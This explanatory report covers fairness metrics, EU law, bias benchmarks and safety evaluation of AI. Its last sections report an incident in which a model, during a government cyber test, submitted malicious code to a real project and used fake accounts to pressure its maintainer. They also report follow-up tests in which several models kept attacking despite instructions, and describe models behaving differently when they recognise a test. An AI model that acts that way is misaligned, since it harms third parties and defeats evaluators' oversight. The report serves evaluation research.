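If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. In that case, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that when base rates are unequal, a system can satisfy both criteria only by selecting people at random.

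The lender can choose which criterion to satisfy by changing how it treats group B:

| What the lender equalises | B's approval rate | B's TPR | B's FPR | B's PPV | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 0.76 |
| PPV, keeping TPR at 80% | 30% | 80% | 8.6% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Approval rates, at best | 50% | 100% | 28.6% | 60% | 1.00 |

Group A's figures stay at 50%, 80%, 20% and 80% throughout. "At best" means that the lender approves all 300 people in group B who would repay. To reach 500 approvals, it must also approve 200 who would not.

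This conflict explains a well-known dispute about COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, its developer, answered that defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right. In data on 6,150 defendants, the reoffending rate was 51% for black people and 39% for white people. With base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Some critics objected that ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance in error rates at a higher cut-off.

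In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who do not. A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every case perfectly. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as software. Even perfect prediction violates demographic parity when base rates differ, as in the example of the lender with perfect foresight.

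*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the result with a calibrated score, a single cut-off of 0.50 and the same base rates as in the loan example. The groups' PPVs are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%. However, the false positive rate is 26.7% in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3% in the other, while the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. If a lender used this score to decide loans, it would refuse more than half the people in the group with the lower base rate who would have repaid.

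According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work showed that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ between groups. The paper adds that if developers remove all information about group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, nothing useful for prediction remains.

### Managing the conflict

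Some researchers think these theorems make the practical problem look worse than it is. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality. They found many models that came close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible metrics at once.

The loan example suggests that tolerances help when base rates are close but do little for a gap of 20 percentage points. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 30%, equalised odds would give it an approval rate of 47% and a PPV of 77%, against 50% and 80% in group A. The impact ratio would be 0.94, well within tolerance. This fits a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness on all three of their conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

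Another approach is to choose the fairness metric that fits the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives three examples. When a medical screening test leads to further examination, the main danger is missing a sick person, so equal false negative rates may matter most. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. When a doctor applies one cut-off to a clinical score, the score has to mean the same thing for every patient, so calibration is the priority.

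Chouldechova shows how to connect a metric to a harm. Suppose courts add two years to the sentence of everyone rated high risk. If the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 4.8 months longer in prison than comparable white defendants. However, a high-risk rating sometimes brings extra support instead of a harsher penalty. In that case, the same gap would mean that black defendants who would not have reoffended receive extra support more often than comparable white defendants.

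This approach is the most useful of the replies because it makes the evaluator state who is harmed and how. It doesn't settle every case, since a single decision can harm people in several ways. A creditworthy applicant in group B is harmed if the lender refuses her, an applicant who can't repay may be worse off with a loan, and the lender wants to limit its losses. Each could reasonably prefer a different metric. An evaluator who chooses a metric after seeing the results can also find a harm to justify almost any choice.

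The base rates may be unfair too. If lenders have charged group B higher interest, that will be part of the reason its members default more often. If the police arrest black people more readily, arrest records will exaggerate the difference in reoffending. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends addressing the social causes of unequal base rates. This would remove the conflict between the two metrics, but most companies that have to choose a metric cannot do it.

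Equalising base rates in a dataset can make a system appear fair without removing the disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The system then appeared fair on the usual metrics, but they still found an absolute disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications.

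### Comparison with EU non-discrimination law

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination but gives no formula for measuring fairness. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) finds this definition in three directives, which cover racial and ethnic origin, equal treatment in employment, and equality between women and men at work.

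Demographic parity and the impact ratio come closest to measuring a particular disadvantage, because both compare outcomes across groups. If groups A and B were ethnic groups, approval rates of 50% and 38% could support a claim. The lender would reply that it has a legitimate interest in being repaid. A court would then have to decide whether this system was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue that interest. It might consider whether another model could predict repayment as well with a smaller gap, which none of the formulas measures.

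A fairness metric alone can't determine whether a system is lawful. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on monitoring hiring software, explains that courts judge each case on all its circumstances. They may find discrimination in a system that looks fair on a particular metric, or accept a disadvantage that has a proper justification. The paper still recommends metrics for spotting risks.

The law on indirect discrimination is flexible, but *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) counts its lack of a clear rule as a weakness when algorithms make decisions. The paper also points out that many algorithmic decision systems are "black boxes". A refused applicant sees only her own decision, so she can't calculate an approval rate.

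The law also limits how a company may fix a bad fairness score. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by giving groups different cut-offs and, where necessary, making some decisions at random. A lender using this method would refuse some applicants who would have got the loan if they belonged to another group, and a court could well treat this as direct discrimination.

### Examining data for bias under the AI Act

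The bias rules in the European Union's AI Act mostly concern data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the places where the system is meant to be used and the people it is meant to be used on.

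None of this specifies a metric or an acceptable gap. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* finds that the 2026 amendments don't either, so the choice depends on providers, standards bodies and how non-discrimination law is interpreted. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that providers also face the difficulty of knowing which biases in data lead to discriminatory models, and how much evidence is enough to show that they looked for them. The lender's data might include too few applicants from group B, wrong records of who defaulted, or a postcode that reveals ethnicity, and each problem needs a different check.

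Teodorescu and colleagues argue that a lack of quantified metrics creates a liability risk that would deter investment. They propose a public dashboard that shows several fairness metrics for each system. Publishing several metrics is better than writing one into law, because a system legally required to satisfy equalised odds would have to violate predictive parity wherever base rates differ between groups.

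The Act's documentation rules require providers to report a high-risk system's accuracy for specific persons or groups, as McCormack and Bendechache note. In the loan example, the system makes the right decision about 800 of the 1,000 people in each group, so the provider would report 80% accuracy for both. These figures would be correct but would not show the gaps in approval rates or PPV.

A provider can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to them. But EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law, and analyses the exception for checking bias in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)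 has since moved that exception to a new Article 4a and widened it.

Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may use special categories of data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The provider must restrict access to the special-category data and their reuse, not share them with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The amendment extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

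Sex and age are not special categories, so an evaluator needs this exception to compare ethnic groups but not to compare women with men. The ban on access by other parties could make independent audits harder. *Co-designing for Compliance* explores one way to address this, multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

The amendments also gave providers 16 more months to resolve this. The duties for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

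### How BBQ tests language models for stereotypes

The fairness formulas for loans require a decision and a correct outcome. Most uses of a general-purpose language model have neither, so evaluators often use benchmarks with invented situations. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022.

BBQ contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions, which software generated from templates the researchers wrote by hand. The questions cover nine characteristics, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation, and two combinations, race with gender and race with socio-economic status. Each template draws on a stereotype documented elsewhere.

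A question in the style of BBQ might begin, "A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both applied for a job in IT support." The model must then answer "Who is bad with computers?" by choosing the 25-year-old, the 70-year-old or "can't be determined". The text doesn't say who is bad with computers, so the correct answer is "can't be determined". BBQ calls this an ambiguous context.

In the disambiguated version, an extra sentence supplies the answer, such as "The 25-year-old had never used a mouse, while the 70-year-old had repaired servers for decades." The model should now choose the 25-year-old. Each template also includes an opposite question, such as "Who is good with computers?", and versions in which the two people swap roles. The correct answer therefore matches the stereotype about half the time, so a model can't score well by always picking or always avoiding the older person.

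Evaluators calculate accuracy separately for the two kinds of context. They also calculate a bias score from the answers that name a person. In disambiguated contexts it is

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

An answer counts as stereotyped if it fits the stereotype, whether it blames the 70-year-old for being bad with computers or credits the 25-year-old with being good. The score runs from −1, when every such answer contradicts the stereotype, to 1, when every one matches it. In ambiguous contexts, evaluators multiply the result by the error rate:

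bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions. It correctly declines to choose in 900 cases and names a person in the other 100, and 70 of those answers fit the stereotype. The bias score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.04, or 4%. If the model named a person in 500 cases and 70% of those answers still fit the stereotype, the score would be 20%. Multiplying by the share of wrong answers makes sense because a model that rarely guesses does less harm than one that has the same leaning but guesses often.

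A low bias score doesn't show that a model is fair. A model that picks people at random has a bias score near zero because its mistakes cancel out. A model that always answers "can't be determined" has perfect accuracy in ambiguous contexts but gets every disambiguated question wrong. An average across characteristics can also hide bias, because stereotyped answers about religion can cancel out anti-stereotyped answers about age. A reader needs the accuracy and bias score for both ambiguous and disambiguated contexts, preferably for each characteristic.

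In the original BBQ tests, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate on disambiguated questions when the right answer matched the stereotype than when it contradicted it. Those models are now very old. BBQ's stereotypes come from the United States. Accuracy on BBQ tends to rise with a model's general reasoning ability, so a better score may not mean a fairer model. A model that picks "can't be determined" on BBQ could still write a worse reference letter for an older worker.

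### Swapping names and groups

A more direct test is to give a model the same task several times and change only the person's group. An evaluator might have the model score the same CV under a name that people associate with White men, then under names that suggest other groups. With enough CVs and names, differences in average scores should reflect the names and not the qualifications. Some evaluators state the group outright, as in "a 60-year-old Black woman". Others swap single words in a sentence and compare the probability the model assigns to each version.

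These tests don't require anyone to know which candidate would have done the job better, so they avoid the problem of unequal base rates. They resemble counterfactual fairness but test only a narrow version of it, since everything else on the CV stays the same. A name can suggest class or age as well as race, which makes it hard to tell which of these influenced the model's output.

The results depend heavily on the models and the set-up. Wilson and Caliskan found a strong preference for White-associated names in models that rank documents by similarity. In 2025, An, Huang and colleagues had chatbot-style models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could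 change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in stripped-down tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details, including a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as their college. A good result from a bare CV and a one-line instruction is therefore weak evidence that a product will be fair when recruiters add detailed company information.

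### When identical treatment is the wrong target

A name-swap test is valid only if the model should treat both versions of the prompt alike. It usually should for a CV, but not for every question. If a deaf candidate and a hearing candidate both ask how to prepare for a telephone interview, the deaf candidate needs to know about alternatives such as a text-based interview. EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, so identical advice could leave out an option the deaf candidate is entitled to.

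Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built eight benchmarks with about 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when groups differ in a relevant way. Some questions concern facts, such as that the military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women. Others concern values, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. The researchers separate the two kinds because a factual question has a correct answer that anyone can look up, whereas people may reasonably disagree about harm.

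In a test of ten models, some with excellent scores on existing fairness benchmarks did much worse on questions that require distinguishing between groups. Common methods of reducing bias could also make a model treat groups alike when it shouldn't. An evaluator who used only BBQ and name swaps would see such a model's scores improve.

Tests of equal treatment are still useful, but an evaluator has to decide, for each kind of task, whether group membership should affect the answer, and write down why. It often should for medical or legal advice and almost never should for shortlisting.

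### Accessibility and participation

The EU's expert group included two more things under fairness, accessible design and the participation of affected people, and the metrics above cover neither.

The loan formulas count only people who applied. If a blind person can't complete the form because its buttons have no labels, she is never counted among the 1,000 applicants in her group. The lender could satisfy demographic parity for disabled people even if its form kept many of them from applying. An evaluator could detect this by recording how many people start the form and give up, and by watching disabled people try to use it. McCormack and Bendechache also suggest checking the design against published accessibility standards. This takes less work but, as with the invented website in the previous section, may miss the problems that stop people from finishing.

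Participation is harder to count. ALTAI has one general question about it, and McCormack and Bendechache find somewhat more detail elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to make relevant experts available throughout a system's life, and several questionnaires also cover expert involvement. Of the questionnaires McCormack and Bendechache discuss, only Landers and Behrend's covers both the community's part in the design and the reactions of the people affected.

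Loan applicants may disagree with experts about which mistakes matter most, so experts can't speak for them. A bank that asked applicants might learn that they would accept a lower approval rate in exchange for a quick explanation and a second chance to apply. An evaluator could record whom the bank consulted, what they asked for, and which requests led the bank to change the system. The number of people consulted is poor evidence of participation if none of their requests led to a change.

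## Measuring safety

Safety tests have much less in common than fairness metrics, which often conflict but all compare how a system treats different people. Engineers testing medical software want to know how often it fails and how badly those failures hurt patients. A company testing a chatbot may count how often it declines to explain how to build a bomb. Government evaluators may want to know whether a new model could break into a computer network, or whether it would do so without permission.

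In AI evaluation, "safety" can mean that a system works reliably in a defined use, that it refuses to produce harmful content, or that a general-purpose model or agent lacks dangerous capabilities or does not act dangerously. Evidence of one is often not evidence of another. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can't attack a network or write a threatening letter, but a patient could die if it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. A chatbot that refuses every question about poisons won't help anyone make one, but it also won't help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. A model that declines harmful requests in conversation may still do harm when it works alone on a long task.

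### Scoring the risks of a system in use

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The AI Act defines risk in the same way. If both quantities are known, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability of the failure × harm if it happens

Suppose the software for emergency patients makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 10,000, which shortens that patient's life by five years on average. With one patient in 100, it makes a minor mistake that adds an hour's wait. Averaged over all patients, that is 4.4 hours of life lost and 36 seconds of extra waiting per patient. Even if an hour of waiting were as bad as an hour of lost life, the fatal mistakes would do over 400 times as much harm as the minor ones.

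Before a system is in use, evaluators rarely know these numbers. A common substitute is the risk priority number (RPN), which comes from an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a system could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A high detectability rating means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The team then multiplies the ratings:

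RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a sprained ankle as urgent | 3 | 7 | 5 | 105 |
| Ranks a heart attack as minor | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Stops working at busy times | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

In this exercise, the team has to consider how someone would notice each failure. If a nurse checked every patient the software ranked as minor, the detectability rating for the missed heart attack might fall from 5 to 2, and its RPN from 100 to 40.

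The RPN ranks risks poorly, though. In the table, the sprained ankle ranks above the heart attack. If one team member persuaded the others to rate the ankle's severity 2 instead of 3, its RPN would drop to 70 and the order would reverse. The ratings show only which failure is worse, not by how much, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. The scale is also coarser than it looks, because the product of three ratings can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

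### Robustness tests and the AI Act

A robustness test checks whether a system keeps working when conditions change. An evaluator might run the software on ordinary patient records, on the same records with typing errors, on the same records with blood pressure readings missing, and on records from a hospital with different equipment. Suppose it ranks 94%, 93%, 81% and 72% of patients correctly in these four tests. The average is 85%, but the result for the second hospital is only 72%. An evaluator should report the worst result as well as the average, and bear in mind that the test covers only the changes someone thought to include.

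Rare failures are hard to rule out. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that fatal mistakes affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 cases with no fatal mistakes. At the same confidence level, 300 cases with no failures only rule out failure rates above about 1%.

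The AI Act requires risk analysis for high-risk systems, which include software that prioritises emergency patients. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate those that could arise in normal use or foreseeable misuse. Providers must update this analysis with data from the system's actual use. They should remove risks through design where technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

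Before the system goes on the market, providers must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because a provider that has already seen a failure rate of 2% can easily find reasons why 3% would be acceptable. But the Act contains no thresholds, and requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The overall judgement is useful because small risks add up. If a system had 50 independent hazards, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year would be almost 5%.

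Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Mistakes caused by understaffing on a hospital's night shift might therefore fall outside it, even though they can harm patients.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups. It must also withstand attacks, such as corrupted training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. Evaluators still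 need to test the two separately, because a system's performance on random typing errors is weak evidence of how it will handle an attacker who searches for changes that cause mistakes.

Article 15 largely leaves measurement methods to others. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, in cooperation with bodies that specialise in measurement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, eight months later than for listed uses such as emergency care.

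### Refusal and over-refusal

Chatbots have no single defined use, so their developers often test them for harmful content. A typical benchmark contains harmful requests, some of them worded to get round the model's safeguards, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Such wording is called a jailbreak. Evaluators use three main rates:

refusal rate = harmful requests refused / all harmful requests

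attack success rate = attacks that produce harmful content / all attacks

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful requests, all of them attacks, and 100 harmless ones.

| Invented model | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 90% | 0% |
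| Refuses selectively | 92% | 5% | 6% |

A model that refuses everything gets perfect scores on the first two measures, though it is useless. Only the harmless requests reveal this problem, and the best ones for this purpose resemble harmful requests, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. The selective model answers eight harmful requests, but its attack success rate is 5% because three of the answers are too vague or inaccurate to help anyone do harm.

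Even a modest over-refusal rate can affect many people. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the selective model refuses 92 of them, along with 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 87% of its refusals are mistakes. A company might accept this for requests about biological weapons but not for medical questions.

An attack success rate means little unless the evaluator states how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

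Somebody must also decide which answers are harmful. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who had built a mental health benchmark, said even psychiatrists had trouble agreeing on what counted as harm. He had run several training sessions and rounds of rating to improve agreement. Other developers thought some disagreement reflected real differences in values. If so, training raters until they agree could remove information about those differences. The choice of raters affects the score, which is one reason harm benchmarks can score the same model differently.

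The industry developers said they relied on internal tests, user logs and user feedback for their safety decisions rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is.

### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks. It counts any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, so its sample includes bias tests such as BBQ as well as jailbreak tests.

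Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81%) test for risks their designers already know about, usually with prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of expected problems, for example by rewriting a prompt automatically until it gets past the safeguards. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers understand but safety evaluators often overlook, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two look for behaviour nobody anticipated.

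Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a fixed test can only cover problems its designers know to look for. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends adding red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and monitoring after release. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks document their blind spots, but only 72 of the 210 do, a fault that is easier to avoid. A reader of the others could easily mistake a good score for a general assurance of safety.

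Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. By this measure, a crude insult and usable instructions for a poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks grade severity, and just 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. In the other 22, the grades come from their developers' judgement or a language model, or have no stated basis. The gap between grades 2 and 3 may therefore mean as little as it does in an RPN.

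Sixty-eight percent of the benchmarks use single exchanges, so they would miss a harmful request that a user spreads over ten innocent-looking messages. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends because people classified the benchmarks by hand.

### Adjusting for how often people ask

Most refusal rates give every category of harm equal importance, however rarely users ask about it. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

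adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. The example model is Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. Its refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions with chatbots.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Adjusted frequency | Per million requests |
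|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 11,500 |

These figures differ from the table in the paper's main text, which contains an error. The table apparently swaps both the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, which makes violence look like the larger exposure when sexual content is. It lists refusal rates of 80.6% for violence and 84.8% for sexual content. With those rates, the formula yields about 1.5 × 10⁻³ and 9.0 × 10⁻³, but the printed results are 1.15 × 10⁻² and 1.2 × 10⁻³. In the appendix, the refusal rates are the other way round and the results follow from the formula.

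The adjustment can change which model looks safer. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of the benchmark's harmful requests, while the smallest Llama 3 model refused only 70.9%. But Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content, by far the most common of the four categories. The four adjusted frequencies add up to about 2.0% of requests for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, so Llama looks safer after the adjustment.

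Few people would choose a model on that basis, because the adjustment doesn't account for severity. One answer that helps someone harm themselves may be worse than a thousand pieces of erotic fiction. The formula also leaves out over-refusal and counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. It relies on the benchmark's prompts being about as hard to refuse as the requests in WildChat, whose users may not be typical. A permissive model could also attract more people who want harmful content.

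Yu and colleagues add severity in a rough estimate of a chatbot company's yearly liability for copyright infringement. The model they consider, GPT-4 Turbo, gave in to 0.6% of the copyright-related attacks in a benchmark called HarmBench. They assume that 1% of requests are relevant attacks, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment, that the platform receives 3.65 million requests a year, and that a typical award is $31,591:

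0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

They round each factor and get about $10,000. However, $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average and the expected liability are both about 13 times higher. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows how much a risk estimate can depend on rare, severe cases.

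A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the study's standard for a good response in 12.5% of answers. Because many more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, the study estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm at about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. A health authority deciding where to intervene would care more about total harm than about the 12.5% rate, which would matter more to a parent choosing between the two.

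### Systemic risk in general-purpose models

Tests of the most capable general-purpose models focus mainly on the rarest and most severe harms. The large-scale dangers of these models are "systemic risks" under the AI Act. Vanschoren summarises the definition as risks that have a significant impact because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

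The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) translates this into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to draw up a list of systemic risks for each model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Signatories must always include four risks:

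- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour on a large scale;
- loss of human control over a model.

Discrimination isn't one of the four, although a provider could identify it as a systemic risk to fundamental rights. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code while only one examines fairness.

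For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which harm could occur. It then gathers background information such as forecasts and records of past incidents, evaluates the model, models and estimates the risk, and monitors the model after release. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete the full process before putting the model on the market and run lighter tests at intervals, which it might set by the amount of computing used in training.

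This is closer to safety engineering than a refusal benchmark is, because the company has to consider how harm could occur and how severe it would be. But there are no past AI-assisted pandemics on record from which to calculate a probability. The estimates will therefore rest heavily on expert judgement, and a company that wants to release its model has an interest in keeping them low.

The Code also sets expectations for how hard evaluators should try to find a model's dangerous capabilities, which a careless test can miss (under-elicitation). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The tests should match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way it is expected to be used. Evaluators can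 give the model more computing time, better tools, extra training or more attempts.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, so evaluators usually switch off safeguards and encourage the model to succeed. Tests of conduct measure what the model will do and need conditions that resemble real use, so a single set-up rarely works well for both.

### The UK testing incident

In July 2026, a capability test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, unexpectedly produced evidence about how a model behaves. In a cybersecurity challenge, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 runs,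 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The model did such things in nine of 43 runs (21%), but this isn't an estimate of how often it would do them for an ordinary customer, because the task was to break into a network and some of the usual safeguards were missing. The incident does show that the model was capable of such things and did them without being told to target those people.

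During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas" who were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. They recreated the moment before it with simulated tools and no internet access. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

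With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

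An evaluator who only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them. The questions and the simulated task were both meant to show whether it would respect them, but they gave opposite results, so their convergent validity was poor. The researchers found a similar gap in most of the other models they tested, though its size depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

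Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios they had created to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reasons in its written reasoning when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
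| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test. The scenarios covered only cybersecurity, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

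### When models recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether the models realised they were in a test, because this awareness can distort results in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no real victims, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it suspects that evaluators are checking its conduct, it may behave unusually well and look safer than it is.

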